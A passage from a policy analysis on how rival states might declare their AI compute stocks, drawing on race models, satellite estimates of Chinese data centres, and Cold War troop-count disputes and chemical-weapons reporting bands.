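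Overall, the models support hiding the gap only when the rivals are close, the race is decisive and the secret is hard to discover by other means. Countries A and B are far apart in compute, which favours disclosure. The main reason for caution is that B could well be a frustrated but capable laggard. Even then, withholding A's total would help only if it kept B from realising it was behind.

### Races that last and rivals that choose what to say

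Emery-Xu and colleagues list several things their model leaves out. In the model, states cannot spy on each other, choose what to disclose, or make agreements that depend on each other's behaviour. They also cannot release only part of the information or update it every year. Work from 2026 addresses some of these omissions.

Rivals that are trying to restrain themselves also need information to check on each other, and delays in getting it can undermine their restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two AI firms that can race or slow down to the pace of safety research, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development and the delay is one year, a firm that cheats can gain a lead worth six months of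 full-speed work before its rival finds out. If the risk of disaster is very low, the firms race whatever the delay. If it is intermediate, they can both hold back only if the delay is short enough, and if it is very high, they can hold back however long the delay.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always make a race safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops developing can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If news is slow, both firms may race forever. But if they have only moderate trust in each other, faster news can tempt each to keep going until it sees the other stop. In one example, the firms can't stop together once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units of time. Stopping becomes worthwhile again only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units, because a firm that stops first can then expect a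 rational rival to follow quickly.

The compute gap also affects how long an agreement can last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a leader that pauses while a follower six months behind might secretly continue. The follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, but this contribution shrinks as it closes the gap, so it needs 12 months to catch up. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Compute also grows during the pause. If it doubled every six months, the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 5.7 after two years. These figures depend on assumed values, but they show why two countries planning a pause would need to know each other's compute even if they already knew the capability gap.

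Another problem with voluntary disclosure is that the states or companies with the most to lose may stay silent. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that has found a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. The warning helps others defend themselves, but a rival may take it as a sign of progress and speed up. In the paper's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival accelerates after 61% of warnings. Adding a confidential channel that the rival can't see cuts the 61% figure to 8%. If the leader's advantage were insurmountable, news of its progress would discourage the rival instead.

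The laboratories in Ding's paper disclose dangers rather than how many chips they have, so the percentages don't apply to compute declarations. But the same selection problem would probably arise if declarations were optional. Country A might keep quiet when its lead was small enough for Country B to challenge, and publish its total when the lead was large enough to discourage B from trying.

Country B may also care less about the size of A's lead than about what A will do with it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts earlier models of military signalling to this problem. In its model, the leading state knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to violate the other's sovereignty, but the other state does not. An exact count of A's chips could confirm that A was close to such an advantage without showing whether A would use it that way.

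## What a rival already knows without a declaration

Most governments partly know the gap between themselves and a rival, whereas the models of racing treat it as either known or hidden. If Country A already believes that Country B has between 1.9 and 2.1 million H100-equivalents, B reveals very little by declaring 2 million. A would learn a great deal from the same declaration if its estimate ran from 1 to 5 million. Intelligence agencies rarely publish such estimates, but independent researchers do, and a government with its own satellites and informants can probably make estimates that are at least as good.

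### Estimating one site from above

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre full of them needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, explains its usual method in *Largest AI Data Center*. The group estimates a site's peak power from satellite images, permits and public statements, then works out how much computing that power could support, given the energy efficiency of the chips the owner probably uses.

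Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a campus in Inner Mongolia built by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. They worked in five steps:

1. They bought high-resolution images of the campus's three zones, where the buildings look nearly identical. Those in the North zone have few cooling towers and probably hold no powerful AI chips, so Cottier and Bye left them out.
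2. From the type, size and number of cooling units on the four remaining buildings, they estimated that the computing equipment could draw 286 megawatts.
3. They looked for signs of activity, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" in an image where fans were turning. Three buildings seemed to be running.
4. They assumed that chips go into service four months after their sale, and used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips each building had received. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
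5. They counted each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, for a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so its share could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%, even if the figure for Colossus 2 were exact. The images clearly show that Colossus 2 is far bigger, but they give only a rough idea of how much bigger.

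Some of the uncertainty comes from facts that satellite images cannot show, such as how many server racks are full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for racks in the area. If every rack were full, the same buildings would hold about a third more chips. Estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a year-old figure is less than a third of the current one.

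### Estimating a whole country

To estimate a national total, researchers can start with chip production instead of buildings. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, which would equal about 690,000 H100s in computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output of computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also forecasts that Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need.

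Sales estimates can miss a large transaction. Before export controls stopped it, a Chinese proxy company obtained about 3 million chip dies, the silicon at the heart of processors, from TSMC for Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that they were equivalent to about 1 million H100s, while estimates of smuggling were typically in the tens of thousands of chips. A purchase of that size would be half of Country B's stock.

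Rented chips are even harder to count. Researchers have a fairly good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, but cloud companies don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report, puts the rented total at about 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. An estimate of China's compute could change by a million H100-equivalents or more depending on whether it includes rented chips.

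Published estimates of the gap between the two countries differ too. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites China's official computing-power total alongside an Epoch AI estimate that the United States was ahead about fivefold and a RAND estimate that its lead in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. If each doubling of compute adds 0.25 to capability, as assumed earlier for Countries A and B, a twofold error in the compute ratio changes the estimated capability gap by 0.25.

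An estimate of a country's total may be more accurate than the estimates for its individual sites, depending on whether the errors are independent. Suppose Country A estimates each of B's 50 sites with an error of about 65% either way, close to the error at Horinger, and treats the sites as equal in size. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the error in the total is 65% ÷ √50, or about 9%. Country A would then place B's stock between 1.8 and 2.2 million. But if all the errors come from one wrong assumption, such as the performance of B's main chip, they don't cancel out, and the range is 0.7 to 3.3 million. The actual error is probably between these extremes, because researchers use the same sales data and cooling model for many sites.

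### What stays hidden in each country

American sites are easier to measure, mainly because some owners disclose information about them. The owners of Colossus 1 and 2 disclosed the types and numbers of their chips, so Epoch AI has more confidence in those estimates. Cottier and Bye had to infer the chips at Horinger from sales and construction dates.

Public sources still reveal something about Chinese sites. Work at Horinger began after an official ceremony in 2023, and in September 2026 a local government announced that one of the buildings had passed a completion check. Companies also make claims about their clusters, though these need checking. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript from the AI company DeepSeek and considers whether another firm, Meituan, could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips.

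Secret government sites are harder to find. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their search is good evidence about commercial sites, whose owners have little reason to hide them. A government trying to hide a cluster would presumably build it elsewhere, perhaps inside an existing factory with plenty of power and cooling.

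Satellites also cannot show what the chips are doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses rented compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. American AI companies are also secretive about how they use compute. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR extensive access. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

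The address of a very large data centre is therefore often the least revealing line in a site list. A rival would learn more from the number and type of chips inside, or from an entry for a small or military site it had never noticed.

### How much a chip count says about capability

Even if Country A knew B's stock exactly, it would still have to guess what B could do with it. That guess has become harder because better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

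Before Anthropic published its training compute figures, outsiders had generally assumed they were higher. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the analyst Vladimir Nesov then halved an estimate of the hardware behind one group of Claude models, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that AI companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, and that Anthropic accepted a competitive disadvantage by publishing its own.

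A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs surprisingly few chips. With the chip speed and efficiency assumed earlier for Country B's largest site, a run lasting 90 days needs

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 H100-equivalents

One of Country B's average sites, with 40,000, could finish the run in about 72 days. Horinger would take about 36 days on Cottier and Bye's central estimate of its size, and about 80 days at the bottom of their range. This assumes that Huawei's chips work together as efficiently as Nvidia's, which is generous. Still, the large error in the size estimate hardly affects whether Horinger could train such a model. Whether the developer's algorithms are as good as Anthropic's matters much more.

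backslashN considers this very bad news for AI agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because small unmonitored ones could become dangerous sooner. Nesov replies that the strongest Claude models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, since the statement covers only "most" of them, and that the danger depends on how much compute the worrying capabilities require. Both points seem right. Compute thresholds still have some use, but a treaty would have to lower them as algorithms improved.

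A national total may remain more informative than the size of the largest cluster. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), companies need it for experiments, for producing artificial training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A rival who knows Country B's total of 2 million can therefore infer little about B's best model today, but rather more about how fast B can develop the next few.

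How long a lead in compute lasts also depends on algorithms. Epoch AI measures software progress by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. An older estimate, for 2012 to 2023, was a threefold reduction each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a reduction of 16 to 60 times a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. Country A has four times as much compute as B, so B needs a fourfold gain in efficiency to match something that A can do today with its whole stock:

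| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for a fourfold fall |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6 months |
| 60 times | 4 months |

Country A would also improve during those months, so B would reach A's old level but still be behind. Better algorithms may also help the leader more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that they have benefited developers of large models more than smaller developers.

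### Testing the models themselves

A government can gauge the capability gap with a rival by testing the rival's released models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many such tests into one score. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4. Ten months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. At that rate of improvement, the uncertainty in Gemini's score equals about two to four months of progress. No estimate of a country's chips shows the capability gap nearly as precisely.

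Estimates of computing power and model test scores can give very different impressions of a rival's position. *US vs China*, an anonymous collection of published figures, estimates that the United States has seven to eight times as much compute as China, using a 2025 dataset that covers only 10–20% of the world's clusters. It also cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model leads the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points. Models with similar test scores can differ more in practice, but a government that inferred the capability gap from chips alone could be badly wrong.

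Data from inside the companies can also mislead. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, against 149 for o3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that loss at OpenAI has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Scores on the capability index have not accelerated nearly as much.

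Public tests cover only the models a developer chooses to release, which is a serious weakness. In November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, while Fable 5.2, its best released model, scored 179.4. A state could keep a military model secret for much longer. Tests also don't show how many copies of a model a country can run at once, so a rival still needs to know about the country's chips.

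### The Warsaw Pact decides to publish

In July 1988 the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers met in Warsaw to discuss publishing figures on their forces. The *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* records a debate over how much to tell an opponent who already knew a lot.

The Soviet minister, Dmitri Yazov, said the two alliances had about the same number of troops. The Warsaw Pact had about 30,000 more tanks, though NATO's were better. The Pact also led in artillery by about 1.2 to 1, while the Americans had more aircraft. Yazov warned that the West would treat a badly prepared publication as a victory. But he insisted that the figures be accurate, because the opponent already knew them to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. "We can no longer hide anything," he said. If the Pact declared too little, Western intelligence would notice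 and accuse it of lying. If it declared too much to cover up its shortages, on-site inspectors would expose the deception.

Several of the ministers wanted more control over the release of the figures, though nobody in the summary argued for false ones. Heinz Kessler of East Germany wanted the ministers to decide on publication after another check. Milan Václavík of Czechoslovakia wanted generals to go over the data, Vasile Milea of Romania proposed a commission in each army, and Ferenc Kárpáti of Hungary asked for thorough preparation. Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general, reminded them that they would publish only totals, with no breakdown by country or theatre of war. Summing up, Florian Siwicki of Poland added that the propaganda machine must be ready, so that the opponent could not use the figures to justify a new round of the arms race.

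Yazov had hoped to agree on publication in October, but the figures did not appear until January 1989, when they filled a page of Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* compared them with NATO's estimates:

| Warsaw Pact forces | Declared by the Pact | Estimated by NATO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 3,573,100 | 3,090,000 | +16% |
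| Tanks | 59,470 | 51,500 | +15% |
| Artillery, rocket launchers and mortars | 71,560 | 43,400 | +65% |
| Combat aircraft | 10,659 | 8,250 | +29% |
| Helicopters | 2,785 | 3,700 | −25% |

The declaration gave the Pact a lead of 28,780 tanks and an artillery ratio of 1.25 to 1, which agrees with what Yazov had told his colleagues in private. The ministers apparently did not invent separate figures for the public.

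Even so, their tank total was about 8,000 higher than NATO's estimate, eight times the error Yazov had described. Much of the disagreement came from definitions. The Pact included light tanks and guns of 75 millimetres or more, while NATO counted only main battle tanks and guns of at least 100 millimetres. The Pact also counted naval personnel, and because NATO had about twice as many, this helped the Pact claim "rough parity". Countries A and B could similarly disagree about whether to count rented chips or chips in storage.

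Yazov's reasoning would give a state declaring compute today less reason to be honest. An error of 1,000 tanks was less than 2% of the declared total. At Horinger, the true figure could be 56% below the central estimate or 74% above it, which leaves much more room for cheating. Yazov's other reason for honesty, that inspectors would catch an exaggeration, applies only if the parties allow inspections.

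Gribkov's insistence on totals is also harder to apply to compute. If Yazov was right that NATO already knew the totals, the Pact gave away little by publishing them. But a rival may know more about a country's largest computing sites than about its total compute. Country B might therefore give away less by confirming the addresses of its ten most conspicuous sites than by declaring that it has 2 million H100-equivalents. Country A, whose companies announce much of what they build, would probably give away less than B with either kind of declaration.

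The Soviet Union also had political reasons to be candid. By the time the figures appeared, it had announced that it would cut its army by 500,000 men, and new talks on conventional forces were due to open in March. Good Western intelligence made lying risky, but Moscow could still have stayed silent, as it had for decades.

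## Declaring only a national total

The shortest useful declaration of compute would fit on one line. Country A would declare that it had 8 million H100-equivalents on 1 January, and Country B that it had 2 million. Both would then know that A had four times as much compute as B, without learning the addresses of each other's data centres.

To produce that one line, the two governments would first have to agree on what to count, and then each would have to get the figures from the owners of the chips.

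### Agreeing what to count

The speed assumed earlier for an H100, 10¹⁵ operations per second, is for numbers stored in 16 bits. The chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much AI work. Some chips are no faster on 8-bit numbers. If all of Country A's chips were twice as fast on them and none of Country B's were, A's lead would be four to one by the 16-bit measure and eight to one by the 8-bit measure. The parties would have to choose a number format, and ideally agree on a single speed for each model of chip.

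NATO and the Warsaw Pact faced a similar choice of units in the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks, held in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 to cut their armies in Central Europe. According to a CIA briefing (1976), the Pact had 950,000 ground troops there to NATO's 790,000, a lead of about 20%. It also had twice as many tanks and 58 divisions to NATO's 25. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson, 2013) records that Lord Carrington, the British defence minister, told Henry Kissinger in 1973 that he would rather judge forces by their effectiveness in combat than by numbers. The two sides settled on manpower anyway, mainly because soldiers were easier to compare than weapons. The CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks* describes manpower as the principal "currency" of the negotiations.

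A total also needs a reporting threshold, since no government can count every chip. Suppose Country A has four times as much computing power as Country B, and owners report only sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents. If A has 15 such sites with 5 million H100-equivalents in total, and B has four with 600,000, the declared totals will show a lead of more than eight to one. A high threshold exaggerates the gap whenever the lagging country keeps a larger share of its chips in sites below the threshold.

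Both totals must refer to the same day. Stocks of AI chips are growing so fast that if A counted in January and B in June, B's total would look much closer to A's than it was.

The hardest rules concern whose chips a state should declare. The invented example has so far kept each country's chips at home and in use. Suppose instead that companies from Country B rent 500,000 of the 8 million H100-equivalents in A, that A's companies own and use another 1 million in third countries, and that 400,000 of B's 2 million are still in warehouses. The gap then depends on the rule, even if nobody lies:

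| Rule | Country A | Country B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips on the country's territory | 8 million | 2 million | 4 to 1 |
| All chips its companies own, anywhere | 9 million | 2 million | 4.5 to 1 |
| All chips its companies own or rent for their own use | 8.5 million | 2.5 million | 3.4 to 1 |
| Only installed chips on its territory | 8 million | 1.6 million | 5 to 1 |

Chips should probably be counted by territory, because inspections and satellite images cover places and can't easily show who rents the chips there. Stored chips should count too, since an owner can install them later. But A's 1 million chips in third countries would then go undeclared unless the host countries also took part. A separate line for chips owned abroad would include them, and another for chips rented to foreigners would show how much of A's total B uses.

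Chips held by a government are easier to include in a total than in a site list. If Country B's army has a secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, B can add it to the national figure without revealing that it exists. Country A could try to find the cluster by subtracting the commercial sites it knows about from the total, but even an estimate of B's stock accurate to within 9% could be off by 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than enough to hide the cluster.

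NATO and the Warsaw Pact each made their own rules for counting troops in Europe, and they counted different forces. NATO (1977) drew up notes for its members on which troops to report. The notes covered ground forces in the reduction area, made up of East and West Germany, the Benelux countries, Poland and Czechoslovakia. For Britain, Canada and the United States, they covered only forces in Europe, and they left out paramilitary forces. When the Warsaw Pact published its own comparison of the two alliances in 1989, it included American ground and air forces with missions outside Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*.

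Air Force Magazine (1989) printed NATO's and the Pact's figures side by side and gave equipment in storage as one example of how their counting differed. NATO credited itself with 16,424 tanks, while the Pact credited NATO with 30,690. The Pact's lead in tanks was 3.1 to 1 by NATO's figures and 1.9 to 1 by its own. Much of the dispute was about what the other side had, which suggests that Countries A and B should agree how to count both stocks before either publishes a number. The alliances published first, and two weeks after the Pact's figures came out, a British minister told Parliament that they still had to agree on common definitions and counting rules (Hansard, 1989).

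### Whether each government knows its own total

In both the United States and China, companies own many of the AI chips. A government can't honestly declare a total it doesn't know, so an international declaration depends on a domestic duty for companies to report their chips.

The United States briefly had a reporting requirement for large computing clusters. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" report its existence, location and computing power. Until the department wrote a permanent definition, the requirement applied to machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. That is about 100,000 H100s measured at 16-bit precision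 or 50,000 at 8-bit, and the order didn't specify which to use.

In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the rule was final. Apparently no similar federal duty has replaced it. The US government couldn't certify a national total today, though it could add up what companies choose to announce or pay for estimates. The old duty wouldn't have produced a national total either. In the example with 15 large sites, it would have captured 5 million of Country A's 8 million H100-equivalents.

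China is closer to having a number ready, because its government already publishes one. The country's "intelligent computing" capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. Chinese statistics normally measure intelligent computing in the 16-bit format, and by that measure the total equals

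2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.2 million H100-equivalents

If the figure used the 8-bit format instead, it would equal only about 1.1 million.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also announced in September that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The ministry wants the monitoring for economic reasons, such as directing customers to idle machines, and has reported that the country's computing facilities are 71.4% utilised. A system that can find spare capacity across the country could also supply most of the figures for a declaration.

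Beijing has also been surprisingly open about growth for a government under export controls. The June total was 177% higher than a year earlier, and TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports the ministry's 2030 goal, which is about 4.5 times the June figure. But publishing a figure that nobody can check is much easier than certifying one to a rival, and a ministry with a growth target has some reason to count generously.

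The announcements don't break the total down by chip type or owner, so outsiders can't easily reconcile it with their own estimates. Huawei's sales of its main AI chip up to March 2026 come to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of the official figure. The rest could come from imported Nvidia chips, older models and other Chinese makers, or from a generous counting rule. The official total presumably leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If one press estimate of about 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026 is right, including them would raise China's total by almost half. It is also unclear whether the monitoring covers military data centres.

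A second Chinese body, the National Data Administration, put the total at 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS, at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If both bodies count the same way, the stock grew by 37% in the next six months, which left the December figure 27% too low by the end of June. Two honest declarations could easily differ by that much just because they have different dates.

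A government that declares only a national total to its rival still needs a detailed list at home. It has to collect a figure for each site, check that the owner and the tenant of the same chips haven't both reported them, and add up the figures. Declaring only the total keeps that list from the rival, but the list could still be stolen or demanded in a later negotiation.

### How concentrated the chips are

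A national total doesn't show how many chips work together. Country A's 8 million H100-equivalents could be in eight sites of 1 million or in 800 sites of 10,000. With the chip speed and efficiency assumed earlier, the largest 90-day training run at a single site would be about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in the first case and 3 × 10²⁵ in the second. Country A would declare the same total in both cases, but without linking its sites it could train a model with a hundred times as much computation in the first.

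A country can also change how concentrated its chips are without changing its total. If Country B moved the chips from 20 average sites into one new building, it would have a cluster of 800,000, four times the size of its largest cluster today, and would still declare 2 million. Its rival would have to detect the new building by satellite.

China already publishes a little about how concentrated its computing power is. TechNode reports that the country had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators (AI chips) each, and that the five-year plan calls for some clusters of 100,000 or more. The 52 facilities therefore contain more than 520,000 chips, though the count doesn't reveal the chips' performance. Countries A and B could similarly declare the size of their largest site as well as their total, without giving addresses. Their declarations would then show that A's largest site is five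 times the size of B's, and that its total is four times as large. But a government that chose a total to avoid hinting at its next training run might refuse to add the second figure.

### The troop count in Vienna

The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks are the best evidence of what happens when a rival doubts a declared total. They lasted almost 16 years without producing an agreement, even though soldiers are in one respect easier to count than computing power, which requires converting older chips into equivalents of newer ones.

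NATO wanted to cap each alliance at about 700,000 ground troops in the reduction area. In November 1973 it presented its own estimates that the Warsaw Pact had 925,000 ground troops there and NATO had 777,000 (Brady, 1981, *Negotiating European Security*). The Pact gave no figures for its own forces until June 1976, when it declared 805,000 ground troops and 182,300 air force personnel as of 1 January.

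The Western estimate of the Pact's air forces was only 17,700 higher than the Pact's own, but the Western estimate of its ground troops was more than 150,000 higher. By the Pact's figures, the two alliances were almost equal in size, and to reach the ceiling the Pact would have had to withdraw 105,000 men and NATO 91,000. By Western figures, the Pact would have had to withdraw over 260,000, nearly three times as many as NATO.

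Western estimates were fallible too. A month after NATO presented its estimates, the CIA (1973) raised its figure for all Pact manpower in the area from 1,040,000 to about 1,130,000. Almost all the increase came from higher estimates of air and air defence forces and from new definitions. The estimate of East German ground troops fell by about 10,000 because analysts reclassified some air defence troops. But the total for ground forces rose by only 2,000, so the West had some reason to trust that figure.

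In March 1978 both sides broke down their totals. The breakdowns showed that the discrepancy was greatest for Soviet and Polish forces, but didn't explain why. That June the Pact accepted the principle of equal ceilings at 700,000, on condition that the West accept its data, but NATO refused. In 1980 both sides updated their figures, and the gap was still about 150,000.

Brady suggests that the two sides may have been counting different people. The West counted everyone in an army uniform, while the East counted everyone who did a job that normally belonged to ground forces. A uniformed soldier who worked on civilian construction, for example, would be included under the Western rule but could be left out under the Eastern one. If so, both totals might have been honest.

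The same disagreement could arise over chips. Suppose 15% of Country B's stock runs weather forecasts and other scientific work. If the rule covers every chip of a listed type, B's total is 2 million H100-equivalents. If it covers only chips used for AI, the total is 1.7 million. Country A can't tell from satellite images which chips are used for weather forecasting.

To settle the dispute, the West asked for more detail, including figures for each division, and for a long discussion of counting rules. The East replied that NATO was using the dispute to learn how the Pact organised its forces, and that the West couldn't promise the next level of detail would settle the matter. The objection was reasonable, whatever its motive, because the 1978 breakdown had already revealed something about the Pact's forces without resolving anything, and division-level data might have done the same.

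A dispute over a compute total could lead to a site list in much the same way. If Country A thought Country B had 2.4 million H100-equivalents and B declared 2 million, A would ask for subtotals by chip type. If the gap was in one type of chip, A might ask for figures by province, then by site. B would have to reveal a little more at each step, with no assurance that the requests would stop.

The parties could reduce this risk by testing their counting rules before exchanging totals. Each could choose two or three sites that the other already knew about, let both sides count the chips, and compare the results. Any disagreement about how to count stored chips or scientific computers would then appear before either government had staked its reputation on a national figure. The Vienna negotiators discussed counting rules only after the totals were on the table, when revising a figure would have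 looked like admitting it had been false.

### Whether data or political will was missing

Some accounts of the talks treat the argument about numbers as a symptom of other problems. Nelson blames a lack of high-level interest, a weak sense of threat and proposals that would have done little for either side's security. Nelson also cites the arms control scholar April Carter, who thought the alliances' incompatible goals were the biggest obstacle. NATO wanted Soviet troops out of Central Europe, while the Warsaw Pact wanted to limit the West German army. Neither alliance was in much of a hurry. The Pact had joined the talks in return for a European security conference, and the Nixon administration used the talks to argue against senators who wanted to bring American troops home.

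The last years of the talks support this view. By the mid-1980s both sides had reduced their proposals for a first step to very small withdrawals. Both proposed that 11,500 Soviet troops leave, while NATO offered to withdraw 5,000 Americans and the Pact asked for 6,500. Governments that badly wanted an agreement could probably have split a difference of 1,500 men. Yet in February 1988 FAS, an association of American scientists, described the talks as still deadlocked over the initial troop data and verification.

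East German military records opened since the Cold War also suggest a political motive. Bluth, a historian of Soviet military policy, used them to study how the Pact approached the talks and found that it sought to keep its advantages in conventional forces while constraining West Germany's forces. A government with that aim would have had little reason to help clear up a discrepancy that spared it a much larger cut.

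This evidence makes it harder to separate data from political will. When the Pact accepted equal ceilings in 1978, it conceded the principle but, in NATO's view, kept its advantage through the troop figures it declared. The dispute over those figures may have been a convenient way for the East to resist, but it was convenient because nobody could settle it. A paper attached to *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks* covered how hard it would be to detect a violation of a troop agreement and, more importantly, to prove one. In the same decade, the superpowers agreed on figures for missiles and bombers in the SALT II treaty, and much of that counting could be done by satellite. Their leaders cared more about that treaty, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that what was being counted mattered as well as political will.

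In October 1988 a British minister complained that the Pact still had not published "proper data" on its forces in Central Europe, according to Hansard's *Warsaw pact central front forces*. Talks on a broader treaty replaced MBFR the following year and succeeded in 1990. Soviet policy had changed by then, which is the strongest evidence that political will had been missing. But the new treaty relied on more than totals. Nelson credits its durability to intrusive confidence-building measures, a category that includes inspections and detailed data exchanges. Political will seems to have made the governments readier to give details without removing the need for them.

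### When an approximate total is enough

The importance of a disputed total depends on how the parties use it. The Pact's figure for ground troops was about 16% below the Western one, but the cut it implied was 60% smaller because the ceiling was close to both totals. Suppose an agreement similarly required Country B to reduce its computing power to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If B declared 2 million, it would have to cut 500,000, but if A believed the true figure was 2.4 million, it would demand a cut of 900,000.

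A freeze at current levels has the same weakness. In November 1980 the Pact proposed a three-year freeze based on the figures it had presented, but NATO had made any freeze conditional on resolving the discrepancy. If Countries A and B froze their stocks at the declared totals, A would believe from the first day that B was 400,000 over its limit, but could not identify a building that held the excess.

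If the totals serve only to inform, the same disagreement does little harm. Country A's lead would be either 4 to 1 or 3.3 to 1. If each doubling of compute adds 0.25 to capability, as assumed earlier, the capability gap would be 0.50 or 0.43. The difference between those two estimates is smaller than the uncertainty about either side's algorithms. Governments that have not yet agreed on limits could therefore start by exchanging bare totals, much as the superpowers exchanged figures for their chemical weapons before fuller inspections.

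## Declaring in capacity bands or after a delay

A government that finds even one exact figure too revealing can declare a range, such as 1 to 3 million H100-equivalents, or release the exact figure after a delay. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already declare the output of many chemical plants in ranges, and the United States has published the size of its nuclear stockpile after delays of six months to several decades.

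### Bands in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The convention bans chemical weapons and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs it. Like an AI treaty, the convention has to deal with goods used mostly for peaceful purposes. It sorts the chemicals it covers into three schedules, and Schedule 3 lists 17 that industry can make in bulk. One is phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

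A state has to declare every site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. It doesn't give the exact tonnage of the site. It picks one of five bands, set out in the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013):

| Yearly output of the chemical at the site | Top of the band ÷ bottom |
|---|---|
| 30 to 200 tonnes | 6.7 |
| 200 to 1,000 tonnes | 5 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes | 10 |
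| 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes | 10 |
| Above 100,000 tonnes | no upper limit |

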